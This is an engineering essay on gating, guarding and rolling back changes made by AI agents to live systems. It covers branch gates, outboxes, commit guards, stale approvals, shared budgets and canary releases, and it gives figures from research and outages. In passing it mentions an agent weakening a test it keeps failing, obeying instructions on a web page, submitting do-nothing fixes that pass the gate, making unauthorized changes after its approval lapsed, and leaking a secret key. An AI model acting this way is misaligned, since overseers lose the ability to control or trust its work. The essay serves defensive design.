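The promoter is a few lines of code that merge a branch after it passes the gate. The agent has no credential for live prices, so it can't publish a price by mistake, by misreading its instructions or by following instructions on a web page. It also can't weaken a test that it keeps failing. It should lose write access to the branch once testing starts, so that it can't change a price after the test has passed. The shop has to make sure that no file the agent can read contains a credential for the live database, a problem that comes up again in the PocketOS deletion. Coucke and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing the separation with permissions on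 the data, and giving validation jobs read-only access.

Other work from Bauplan follows this division more closely. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, built a prototype in which agents repair broken data pipelines on branches, subject to correctness checks. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes a version in which an engineer writes the acceptance test, the platform runs it, and the engineer then reviews and merges the branch. In an unattended pipeline, the acceptance test alone would have to determine whether the branch is merged.

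### Phoenix and the change that does nothing

*Phoenix* (Koech, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of six agents that fix reported bugs in software projects. The agents plan a fix, try to write a test that reproduces the bug, write the code and run the project's tests. If the tests reveal a new failure, the agents get at most two more attempts. Phoenix then opens a pull request, which a person has to merge.

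Phoenix's gate has to work on projects that already have failing tests. In the trial on real bug reports, 10 of the 11 projects not written in Java failed some of their own tests before Phoenix changed anything, so a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked every change to those 10. Phoenix instead runs the tests with and without its changes, and the gate passes if every test that fails with the changes also fails without them.

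The comparison can miss a new fault if the test that would catch it was already failing. For example, if an expired certificate already makes the shop's checkout test fail, a change that breaks the shopping basket may produce the same failed test, and the gate won't detect a new failure.

Phoenix solved 18 of 24 tasks (75%) from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs with tests that check for a correct fix, without breaking anything that had worked. It failed five of the others and ran out of time on one. The paper's introduction gives success rates of 45.7% and 94.9%, which don't match these counts. Koech and colleagues picked the tasks, three from each of eight projects, so the 75% isn't comparable with published scores on the full benchmark.

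In the trial on real bug reports, all 42 pull requests passed the gate, though for the nine in Java projects Koech and colleagues inspected the code instead of running the tests. They read the pull requests and found that only about half were sensible fixes. The rest put generic code in new files. This code broke nothing because no other code used it.

A gate that checks only for harm will pass any change that has no effect. At the shop, the agent could write 180 correct prices to a table that the website no longer reads, and every test for missing, negative or unprofitable prices would pass. A test that fails before the change and passes after it would catch this. Phoenix's agents try to write one for each bug, but the system continues without one if they can't. Writing such a test is easier for the shop, because its gate can load the kettle's page on a test server and check for $29.10.

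### Google's quota outages

Holding a change before it goes live may not prevent harm if nothing tests the change in the meantime. Google has described two outages in which an automatic change waited for weeks before causing damage.

The background to both is a quota system, which limits how much storage or computing power each internal service may use. In October 2020, Google was moving its User ID Service to a new version of this system. The service keeps a unique identifier for every Google account and handles login credentials. Google registered it with the new system but left parts of the old one in place, and those parts wrongly reported the service's usage as zero.

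Nothing happened at first, because quota cuts had a grace period. It ended on 14 December, according to IT World Canada, and automation then cut the quota of the service's database. According to Google's report, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), the main copy of the database could no longer write, so the other copies soon returned outdated data. The service rejects outdated data for security reasons, so logins failed. For 47 minutes, people couldn't use Gmail, YouTube or anything else that required a Google account.

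Google had safety checks on quota changes, but according to the report, they "did not cover the scenario of zero reported load for a single service". Zero is also an awkward value for caps, as described earlier, but a cap on changes in the input could have caught this case, provided that the new system had an earlier usage figure for comparison. An invariant requiring usage to be above zero would have worked even without an earlier figure, since a service that logs in people around the world must use some storage.

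Google's engineers describe the other outage, which they date to 2021, in a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association. A program called the quota rightsizer reduced the quota of any service that consistently used less than it was allowed. It received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in if it was wrong, but never notified anyone that a cut was pending. It then applied the cut and caused a major outage.

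The accounts are similar, but Google's 2024 article doesn't connect its incident with the one in December 2020, and the dates differ.

The article treats those weeks as a hazard state, in which nothing had broken yet but the system was already set up to fail. The engineers see this as an opportunity, because most outages begin within a few seconds. They also found that people had paid close attention to how the rightsizer calculated a quota and much less to where its usage figures came from.

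A delay is a gate only if something examines the change while it waits. When Coucke and colleagues leave a new version in staging for a week, it runs every day and other programs use its output, so faults can appear. A number waiting in a queue isn't run or used, so the delay can't reveal a fault in it.

Suppose the shop holds any server cut beyond its cap for 24 hours, and the agent proposes going from 40 servers to 4. Each server handles 100 requests a second, and yesterday's peak was 3,000. A script could run this test every hour while the cut waits:

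```
needed = 1.25 * peak_requests / 100      # 37.5 servers
pending_servers >= needed                # 4 >= 37.5 is false
```

The test can't catch the agent's mistake if the peak comes from the same broken counter that misled the agent. If the counter is stuck at zero, the test calculates that the shop needs zero servers, so 4 servers would pass. The script should use a figure from a different source, such as the number of payments the shop's bank processed.

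The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody answers before the wait ends. Google's system applied the cut. Discarding it would have wasted some capacity, which is much less harmful than an outage. Applying the change by default makes sense for an urgent security fix, where leaving the live system unchanged is the greater risk. A message about the pending change is worth sending but isn't enough by itself, because it may go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

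### Emails, payments and calls to other companies

A branch can't hold back actions that happen outside the shop's systems. Suppose that, on the night of the soup bowls, the agent also emails 2,000 customers about the kettle's lower price and orders 300 more kettles from the supplier. The gate rejects the branch and the kettle stays at $30.00, but the emails have gone out and the supplier is already filling the order.

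The usual solution is to hold the request for the action in a queue, often called an outbox. The harness sends the email only after the rest of the task has passed its tests. The transactional outbox is an established pattern for messages that accompany a database change, and two research systems from 2026 extend the idea to all of an agent's tools.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give each tool a small adapter, a piece of code that records what the tool affects and whether its effect can be undone. A task then goes through these steps:

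1. While the agent works, Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately, such as a hotel booking that it can cancel. It holds irreversible ones and tells the agent that they are in a queue.
2. When the agent has finished, the harness seals the task, and Atomix rejects anything added later.
3. Atomix waits for earlier tasks that touched the same records. Each task T has a place in the order, e(T), and each record r has a marker, frontier(r), which reaches e only when every task before e that touched r has finished. T may commit when frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record it used.
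4. If the task commits, Atomix sends the held emails. If it fails, Atomix discards them and cancels the reversible actions, starting with the latest.

Atomix treats ordinary database writes as reversible and carries them out immediately. If the shop used Atomix alone, it would hold back the email while customers were already paying the untested price, so the shop would also need the price branch.

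To test the queue, Mohammadi and colleagues created 500 cases in which a task failed and its email should not have gone out. The failures had five causes, including a broken tool, a timeout and outdated data.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Return to a saved point and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

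Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also sent no wrong emails once programmers had set them up for email, which took 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row matters most in practice because the protection depends on somebody labelling each tool correctly, and one wrong label defeats it.

A second experiment used simulated customer service tasks for a shop and made 30% of tool calls go wrong. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks with no leftover damage, while most alternatives finished two or fewer. Returning to a saved point finished 16, but that was the method that had sent 200 wrong emails. In a test that combined faults, competing agents and irreversible messages, three other methods came within about three percentage points of Atomix at the higher fault rate. Its advantage over them was less waiting, fewer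 rejected tasks or less code per tool.

Atomix controls when an action may go out but doesn't check whether it is a good idea. It can include a test of the finished task, but the operator has to supply it. The agent in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) also commits only validated steps, but it validates them using execution errors, a model's review of the work and measures of the model's confidence. It scored 10.6% better than leading alternatives on data analysis tasks. A confidence score may well improve an analysis, but the shop would want a fixed rule before an email goes to 2,000 people.

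*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts an agent's file changes in a private copy of its workspace and its outgoing messages in an outbox. The system also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. At the end of the task, it tests everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards both.

Cordon uses the record of where each result came from to catch problems that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, but Cordon can block the message by tracing it back to the key, even if the summary has changed the wording.

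In another example, which works like a count cap, a cleanup command deletes many files in a folder where the agent has permission to delete. The deletions have so far happened only in the private copy, so Cordon can count them, find that they exceed its limit and discard them before they reach the real folder.

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows, and without protection the harmful action took effect in every one. Stand-ins for existing defenses, such as permission rules, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The test favored Cordon, because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk its rules address and built simplified versions of the competing defenses. The experiment shows that testing a whole task can catch what single-step checks miss, but it doesn't establish a detection rate for agents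 in ordinary use.

There is less evidence on how often Cordon blocks harmless actions. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, agents scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% either way on the other, so it doesn't seem to obstruct ordinary work much. In the risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a person approved every flagged action. When every approval request was refused, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because tasks ended early. An unattended pipeline would have to run in something like this last mode, where every false alarm would keep a task from finishing.

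Both systems protect only the actions that pass through them. If the agent can reach the email service by another route, or a plugin sends data that the system can't detect, nothing stops the email or data from going out. An outbox also can't supply information that has to come from outside. If the agent needs the supplier's delivery date before it can decide on a price, a notice that the order is queued doesn't help, and the shop has to split the work into two tasks.

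Releasing several irreversible actions together is harder still. Suppose the shop's task ends with an order to the supplier and emails to customers. Atomix sends them one after the other, so if the order succeeds and the email service then fails, the task is half done. Mohammadi and colleagues note that software above the tools can't prevent this unless both outside services support a shared commit, and most services don't. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions went out. The shop can reduce the damage by sending the emails last, after the new price is live and the kettles are on their way. Then, if something fails, customers may miss the news but won't have been told anything false.

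## Checking that an approved change is still valid when applied

A change can pass its gate and then become unsafe before the harness applies it. Suppose an agent prepares a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, and asks to promote it, which would make it the copy that other programs read. At 2:00 a.m. the gate finds that the snapshot has passed validation and approves the promotion. At 2:03 a slower test finds corrupt records and marks the snapshot as failed. At 2:06 the harness promotes it anyway, because it has an approval and doesn't check again.

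An approved change can become invalid before it is applied, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In ordinary software the gap between check and use often lasts a fraction of a second, but an agent may read a record, reason about it for minutes, then wait for a tool or a person before it writes. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in language-model agents, using 66 realistic tasks. Rewriting prompts, monitoring the state for changes and fusing tools together reduced the rate of vulnerabilities only from 12% to 8%, so it makes sense to look for a fix in the write itself.

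### Amazon's outage of October 2025

An out-of-date check started a long outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, on 19 October 2025. AI agents played no part. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program writes plans that list the addresses, and three copies of another program apply them. The failure went like this:

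1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in place, started applying it and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed copy overwrote the newer plan with its own. It had made its check only once, at the start.
4. A cleanup process then deleted very old plans, including the one now in use, which left DynamoDB's regional endpoint with no addresses.

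Programs couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB for nearly three hours, and other services had problems until the following afternoon. A check built into each write, allowing only a newer plan to replace the current one, would probably have prevented the third step.

### Three commit guards

A commit guard is a condition that the database tests as part of the write itself, so that the write fails if the condition is false. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compare three kinds:

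- An *epoch guard* blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent read it.
- A *version guard* blocks the write if the record that the agent read has a new version number. The database raises this number whenever somebody changes the record.
- A *predicate guard* blocks the write only if a named safety condition is now false. (A predicate is a test with a true-or-false answer.)

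In their snapshot example, the agent sees version 17 of the record, which has passed validation. Only the first change in this table makes the promotion unsafe:

| Change before the write | Epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| An audit field changes, version becomes 18 | blocks | blocks | allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere, version stays 17 | blocks | allows | allows |

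A predicate guard for the promotion could look like this:

```
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'sales-snapshot'
  AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED'
  AND integrity = 'OK'
  AND promoted = false
-- if this changed 0 rows, the guard blocked the write
```

A version guard replaces the last four conditions with `AND version = 17`. The `promoted = false` line prevents a duplicate if the harness retries a write that already succeeded.

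Reading a record and then writing it in a separate command leaves a gap in which another program can change it, even if both commands run within a millisecond. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a SELECT command normally reads only data committed before it began, so it can miss a change made just before the UPDATE arrives. Putting the condition inside the UPDATE avoids this problem. The database tests the WHERE clause again if another program has just changed the row, according to a passage of the manual that Johnston (2021) discusses on the project's mailing list.

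The fast-forward command for Iceberg branches, described earlier, works like a version guard on a whole table. It fails if the live table has changed since the branch began, so one unrelated price correction at 2:03 would hold up all 180 of the agent's changes.

### How ShiftGuard tested the guards

Zheng and colleagues compared the guards using ShiftGuard, a test system they built with sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, promoting a snapshot, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. They paired harmful changes with harmless ones that affected the same records or monitoring data. The faults included outdated reads, withdrawn permissions and writes that succeeded but appeared to time out.

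In the main test, a script supplied the agent's action, and another program made its change between check and use. The test ran each guard on 3,520 PostgreSQL writes. The other program made a harmful change for 1,600 of them, a harmless change for 1,600 and no change for 320.

| Protection | Unsafe writes, of all writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, of all writes |
|---|---|---|---|
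| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Several of these percentages follow from the experiment's design. The 45.5% is 1,600 out of 3,520, because every harmful change produced an unsafe write when nothing stopped it. The version guard blocked 80% because 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes altered the record. A shop where other programs rarely change the prices would see far fewer of these blocks. The predicate guard's 74.4% also includes some blocked writes, because the scoring counted any valid final result, even one the other program had produced.

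The separate check did no better than no check, because the change always came just afterwards. When Zheng and colleagues let changes arrive at random, a separate check immediately before the write allowed at most 0.2% unsafe writes, which was nearly as good as a guard. Relying on an approval is much more dangerous six minutes after it is given than a millisecond after.

The random test also shows that the version guard blocks more writes needlessly when more of the other changes are harmless. Sixteen programs each made about 20 changes a second, and the agent paused for 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. When 10% of the changes were harmless, 66% of unguarded writes were unsafe, and the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts. When 70% were harmless, it needlessly blocked 45.5%. With 70% harmless changes, the agent safely completed 77.8% of attempts using the predicate guard,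 33.5% using the version guard and 3.5% using the epoch guard.

None of the guards takes long to run. In the main test, the predicate guard took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. Locking the record, so that other programs have to wait, gave an even higher rate of safe completions (89.8%). But a lock has to be brief, because an agent that held one while it reasoned for several minutes would stop everybody else from using the record.

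### Version numbers supplied by the model

Zheng and colleagues also collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. They recorded each proposal and replayed it unchanged under every guard. Without a guard, 39.3% of the proposals led to unsafe writes. The models' stated confidence did not help distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones, since 87% of the proposals fell into the highest confidence band.

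A version guard needs an expected version number, which can come from the agent's proposal or from the harness's own record of what it read. In the replay, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the number, and none did when the harness supplied it.

A model may see version 17 but write 18 in its proposal. If validation then fails and the record moves to version 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes through even though validation failed. Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and accounted for nearly all the unsafe writes in the 4.9% overall rate. Its own unsafe-write rate was 14.7%, while the other two models copied the version number correctly. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, did about as badly as Phi-4-mini in a separate run.

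The harness already has the number, so there is no reason to have a model copy it, even though a stronger model would probably do so correctly nearly every time.

### Hazards outside the declared conditions

A predicate guard tests only the conditions that somebody wrote down. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't cover:

- another program starts using a file just before the agent deletes it;
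- an approval expires before the agent grants a role;
- someone promotes a newer snapshot first;
- another program is already replacing the same password or key;
- the quota for extra workers runs out.

The predicate guard let all five through in every trial. The epoch and version guards blocked the three that changed the record itself. Both missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, because that information was in other tables. Even the epoch guard covers "anything in the system" only if its counter goes up for every relevant change.

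The version guard is therefore cruder, but it catches some mistakes that nobody anticipated. It seems better for a rare, irreversible operation on a record that seldom changes, where a needless block does little harm. For a record that changes often, it is worth writing the predicate guard's conditions.

Conditions can also be present but wrong. The guard missed every withdrawn permission when it read from an outdated copy. When the harness checked permission in a separate service before the write, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe.

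Fixing the file-deletion hazard required both adding the condition "and nothing uses this file" and locking the file's record. The condition alone caught any use that another program had recorded before the deletion began, but it missed all 100 cases in which another program was recording a new use at the same moment. It caught those only when both programs had to lock the record first. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds, and it works only if every program that can start using a file also locks the record first.

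### What agents do after a block

A blocked agent usually tries something else, and the notice it receives affects what it tries. Zheng and colleagues gave the four small models different notices after 1,839 blocks, all in situations where no retry was safe.

| Notice to the agent | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version changed, plus a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, plus the current record | 26.6% |
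| A condition failed, plus the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the condition lowered the rate from 5.2% to 1.6%, a smaller drop than the five points the researchers had set beforehand as meaningful. The guard still applies during a retry, so a poor notice mainly wastes effort. With caps, however, a detailed notice can prompt the agent to split a large change into smaller ones, as described earlier.

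All of this evidence comes from scripted races on one local database. The models were small, and even the two larger ones that Zheng and colleagues added had at most 31 billion parameters. The same team built both the guard and the program that scored it, for the same sixteen operations. The zeros therefore show that the guards work as designed on known conditions, but leave open how many conditions an engineer would forget in a real system.

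### Approvals that outlast the facts behind them

Agent products have had this problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about flaws that vendors had fixed in three coding and assistant products. In five cases, an approval stayed valid after the facts behind it changed. For example, a user approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and the product ran the new version under the old approval. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did.

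Santos-Grueiro also tested much stronger models than Zheng and colleagues did. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and the system altered one of these midway through the task. Each model had 36 such runs without a guard in each condition:

| Model | No notice | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 unauthorized changes | 1 | 2 |
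| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Some of the alterations could not be detected without a notice, so carelessness doesn't explain all of the high numbers in the first column. But where the ordinary tools could have revealed the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in 8 of 14 runs and Sonnet in 9. With a status tool, GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the alteration in 34 runs and Sonnet in only 12. Strong models respond well to a notice, but an operator can't rely on them to check for one.

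In a coding test, the service withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. In twelve runs across GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet, a service that checked only the code's version published every time, while one that rechecked the permission as part of the write never did. After eleven of the twelve refusals, the agents published to staging instead, which their instructions allowed.

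To recheck an approval, the harness needs a record of exactly what was approved. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify the file, the steps or the policy version she had in mind. Its design stores each approval as a structured record, which the program compares with the pending action at commit time. For the shop, the record behind the agent's stated reason should name the items, the prices and the launch ticket, so that a change to any of them invalidates the approval.

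### Rechecking only what matters

Some decisions depend on facts in several systems, so one database condition can't cover all of those facts. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ATR, a program that records the conditions behind each pending action and rechecks the ones that a change affects.

Suppose an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, and something changes while the refund is awaiting approval. If the customer's display name changes, ATR refreshes the name and keeps the refund. If the limit falls to £90, the refund is still valid, but ATR blocks it if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already issued a refund. If somebody corrects the record to show that the product wasn't defective, ATR sends the agent back to reconsider. Any of these changes would trigger a version guard.

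Lyu and colleagues ran 210,000 trials. In the 84,000 trials where the original action was still safe, a guard that reacted to any version change always made the agent replan, while ATR never did. Neither released an unsafe action. This agrees with ShiftGuard's result but has similar limits, since the trials repeat 15 cases, the developers wrote the conditions, and no language model was used.

ATR also depends on complete records. When Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the link between an action and its one critical fact in 10% of cases, 9.97% of unsafe actions went through. In another test, the refund limit fell between ATR's check and the write. All 100 refunds went through when the write checked only the order's version, and none did when it also checked the policy's version. ATR is useful for deciding whether a change matters, but the final check still has to happen inside the write.

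### Budgets that several agents share

Two writes can each be valid and still break a limit together. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each request a one-credit transfer, from different accounts. Each check uses the total of 9 credits spent, so both pass, and the team ends the day at 11. A version guard on the two accounts does not catch this, because the transfers changed different records.

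MasuGate identifies the shared facts that a rule depends on and protects them until the write is complete. In a test with 256 competing transfers and a budget for 50, MasuGate let through exactly 50, while a policy engine that received the current total with each request let through about 80. In a simulated purchasing task, MasuGate completed about 71 orders, all of them valid. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed about 72, of which 59 were valid.

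The shop's limit of 500 price changes a night is the same kind of budget. If two agents both see that the shop has used 450, each can add 50 and bring the total to 550. The shop can keep the count in one record and reserve the changes before making them:

```
UPDATE nightly_count
SET used = used + 50
WHERE night = today AND used + 50 <= 500
```

The second agent's update now fails because the count has already reached 500. The reservation and the price changes should be in one transaction, a group of writes that the database applies together or not at all.

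While one agent waits for a person's approval, another may use up their shared budget. MasuGate can check the budget again after the person answers, but in a test where a rival request arrived during the wait, every pending approval became invalid. When MasuGate reserved the money first, every approval stayed valid and it refused the rival request immediately. However, reserving money let fewer unrelated transfers finish under heavy load. With 64 teams, only 12.4% finished during the one-second wait, compared with 18.0% when MasuGate checked the budget again afterwards.

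These workloads were also scripted and used no language model. The guarantee holds only if every budget change goes through MasuGate, so an engineer who edits the database by hand can still cause an overspend.

### Reading a cap's baseline at the moment of writing

A rate-of-change cap can fail in the same way if the harness reads the old value too early. Suppose the agent reads the kettle's price as $30.00 at 2:00 and proposes $33.00, which is just within the 10% cap. At 2:03 another program cuts the price to $24.00 to match a competitor's sale. If the harness writes $33.00 at 2:06, the price rises by 37.5%, even though the harness approved the change as a 10% rise.

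The database should therefore read the baseline during the write:

```
UPDATE prices
SET price = 33.00
WHERE item = 'kettle'
  AND price > 0
  AND 33.00 BETWEEN price / 1.10 AND price * 1.10
  AND 33.00 BETWEEN midnight_price / 1.10 AND midnight_price * 1.10
```

With the current price at $24.00, the first range ends at $26.40, so the write fails. The second range uses the midnight price to stop small steps from adding up overnight. If either price is missing, the write also fails.

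A smaller intervening change can still go undetected. If the other program had raised the price to $31.00, the write would pass both range checks and overwrite the new price. A version guard would prevent this, but it would also block the write after any other edit to the kettle's record.

AWS's *DynamoDB condition expression CLI example* shows a similar write, which subtracts 75 from a stored price only if the current price is above 500. If the price starts at 650, the first two attempts lower it to 575 and then 500, and the third fails. Although the condition checks the current price each time, if the first command succeeds and the harness doesn't receive the confirmation, a retry takes off another 75. The kettle's statement is safer to repeat because it sets a fixed price instead of subtracting from the current one.

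## Assertions and rollback after a change is live

If a write succeeds but its confirmation is lost, the harness can't determine whether the live system has changed until it reads the value back. This read is the simplest kind of post-commit assertion.

### Three things an assertion can test

An assertion can test whether the write happened, whether the data are still consistent, or whether customers are still getting what they came for:

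```
# did the write happen?
db.price("kettle") == 29.10

# are the data still consistent?
all(i.price < i.list_price for i in items if i.on_sale)

# can customers still buy?
place_test_order("kettle").status == "accepted"
```

Suppose the harness cuts the kettle's price from $30.00 to $29.10 at 2:06 a.m. The database holds the new price and every item on sale costs less than its list price, so the first two tests pass. But the website keeps copies of its pages for speed, and its copy of the kettle's page still shows $30.00. The checkout refuses any order where the page's price differs from the database's, so the third test, a test order, fails. Customers can't buy the kettle either, even though the write was correct.

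The test order isn't enough by itself either. It would still succeed if the agent had left a "sale" label on 50 full-price items, an error that only the consistency test would detect.

Counting real orders is a weak substitute for placing a test order at night. If the shop normally gets 12 orders an hour at that time, it expects two in ten minutes, and the chance of getting none when nothing is wrong is e^−2, or 13.5%. A rule that rolls back after ten minutes without an order would therefore undo about one good change in seven. A test order shows immediately whether orders go through, though the shop has to cancel it before the warehouse packs it.

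Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its workbook on site reliability engineering, says that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. A server configuration that works at 2:16 a.m. may fail at the evening peak, so the script should test it again then.

### Looking before trying again

Reading the value back matters most before a retry. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer, let the write succeed and then dropped the confirmation. When the software repeated any call that returned an error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

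Two small open models ran those trials, but newer commercial models did no better. The duplicate rate was 66% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2. These percentages depend heavily on which services the tasks used. Five of the twelve tasks in the main test had no protection against repeats, and all 400 trials of those tasks ended in a duplicate.

One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every retry so the service can recognize a request it has already carried out. Attaching keys helped little when most services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made all twelve services honor the keys, duplicates fell to zero. The agents then recovered in 97% of the trials where they could do the task without a fault.

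The other remedy is to check whether the write happened before repeating it. On four tasks, this raised recovery from 43% to 75%. When the fault struck halfway through a change with several steps, the check rescued only one of the four tasks. In that task, the agent could see that a new service already existed and continue from there. In the other three, the half-finished state was hidden or the agent had no permitted way to repair it.

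### How an automated canary works

A canary limits how many customers a bad change reaches before an assertion fails. The automated version works like this:

1. A program applies the change to a small share of the live system, such as the requests of one customer in a hundred. The rest of the system is the control.
2. For a fixed time, the program collects the same measurements from both, such as the share of requests that fail.
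3. If the canary is clearly worse, the program returns it to the old version and stops the release.
4. If the two are similar, the program widens the change to perhaps 10% of customers and compares again, until everybody has it.

The program has to measure the canary separately from the rest of the service. In Google's worked example, a faulty release runs on a canary that receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of those requests. The error rate across the whole service is then 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise.

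The check also has to compare the changed and unchanged versions at the same moment, as Meta does, so that a weekend or holiday affects both alike. In Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, about a tool that Google built with Netflix, the control is a freshly started copy of the old version, because a new server often behaves differently from one that has been running for weeks.

A comparison can miss harm that affects both groups. According to *Canary Analysis Service* (2018), Google's system checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either is healthy. If the shop's canary overloads a database that all the servers share, every customer gets slower pages and the two groups still look alike. Google therefore advises testing against absolute limits too.

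A canary suits the shop's server configuration, which can go to one of the 40 servers first. It works less well for prices. With a 1% canary, one customer in 100 would see the kettle at $29.10 while the rest saw it at $30.00, and some would discover the difference by talking to each other. The shop could change 18 of the 180 prices first instead, but then the control would consist of different goods, which have different sales patterns.

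### How many requests a canary needs

A small canary protects customers because few requests reach it, which also makes it slow to reveal a fault. Suppose the shop gets 100 requests a second, 0.1% of them normally fail, and a bad change raises that to 0.3%. The shop runs a 1% canary for ten minutes:

```
requests on the canary:          100 * 0.01 * 600 seconds = 600
errors if the change is safe:    600 * 0.001 = 0.6
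errors if the change is bad:     600 * 0.003 = 1.8
```

The actual number of errors varies by chance. If errors are rare and independent, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k errors when λ are expected is e^−λ λ^k / k!. The bad change therefore produces no errors 17% of the time. If the shop rolls back at two errors, it stops 12% of safe changes and misses 46% of bad ones. If it rolls back at four, it stops only 0.3% of safe changes but misses 89% of bad ones.

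A longer wait and a larger canary both provide more requests. This table sets the number of errors for a rollback so that benign blocks stay below 1%:

| 1% canary for | Or ten minutes with a canary of | Requests | Expected errors, safe and bad | Roll back at | Bad changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1% | 600 | 0.6 and 1.8 | 4 errors | 11% |
| 50 minutes | 5% | 3,000 | 3 and 9 | 9 errors | 54% |
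| 100 minutes | 10% | 6,000 | 6 and 18 | 13 errors | 91% |
| 200 minutes | 20% | 12,000 | 12 and 36 | 22 errors | over 99% |

More requests help because the gap between the two expected numbers grows in proportion to the number of requests, n, while the variation due to luck grows only with its square root. For a normal error rate p and a bad one q, the number of requests that gives about 1% benign blocks and catches about 90% of bad changes is roughly:

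```
n = ((2.33 * sqrt(p) + 1.28 * sqrt(q)) / (q - p))^2
```

The formula gives about 5,200 requests for the rise to 0.3%, slightly fewer than the table shows because errors come in whole numbers. For a rise to 0.2% it gives about 17,000, which takes nearly five hours at 1% of traffic. The formula treats the normal error rate as known, which is reasonable if the control is the other 99% of traffic. If the control is a fresh copy no larger than the canary, the canary needs about two-thirds more requests.

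Large faults show up much sooner. If 20% of requests fail, the 1% canary has about 12 errors after a minute. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes a 1% sample as too small for subtle measurements but large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes. At the shop's traffic, a fivefold rise in errors would take roughly half an hour to detect.

For a slight fault, it makes little difference to customers whether the shop waits longer or widens the canary, because collecting 6,000 requests means 12 extra failures either way. But if a severe fault breaks every request and monitoring takes two minutes to detect it, 120 requests fail with a 1% canary and 1,200 with a 10% canary. It makes sense to start at 1% for a few minutes, looking only for crashes, and then widen the canary to look for smaller problems. Google recommends stages like these.

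The time of day also affects how quickly a canary collects requests. At the shop's peak of 3,000 requests a second, a 1% canary collects 6,000 requests in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 100 minutes at night.

One customer's browser may retry a failing request 20 times, so counting customers with errors is safer than counting errors. Testing more measurements also produces more false alarms. Google suggests using perhaps a dozen at most, and twelve independent measurements, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would stop about 11% of safe changes.

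### Gandalf

The shop makes one set of changes a night, so it can easily guess which change caused a rise in errors. Microsoft's Azure cloud was making more than 300 releases a day in 2018. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the program Microsoft used to work out which release to stop.

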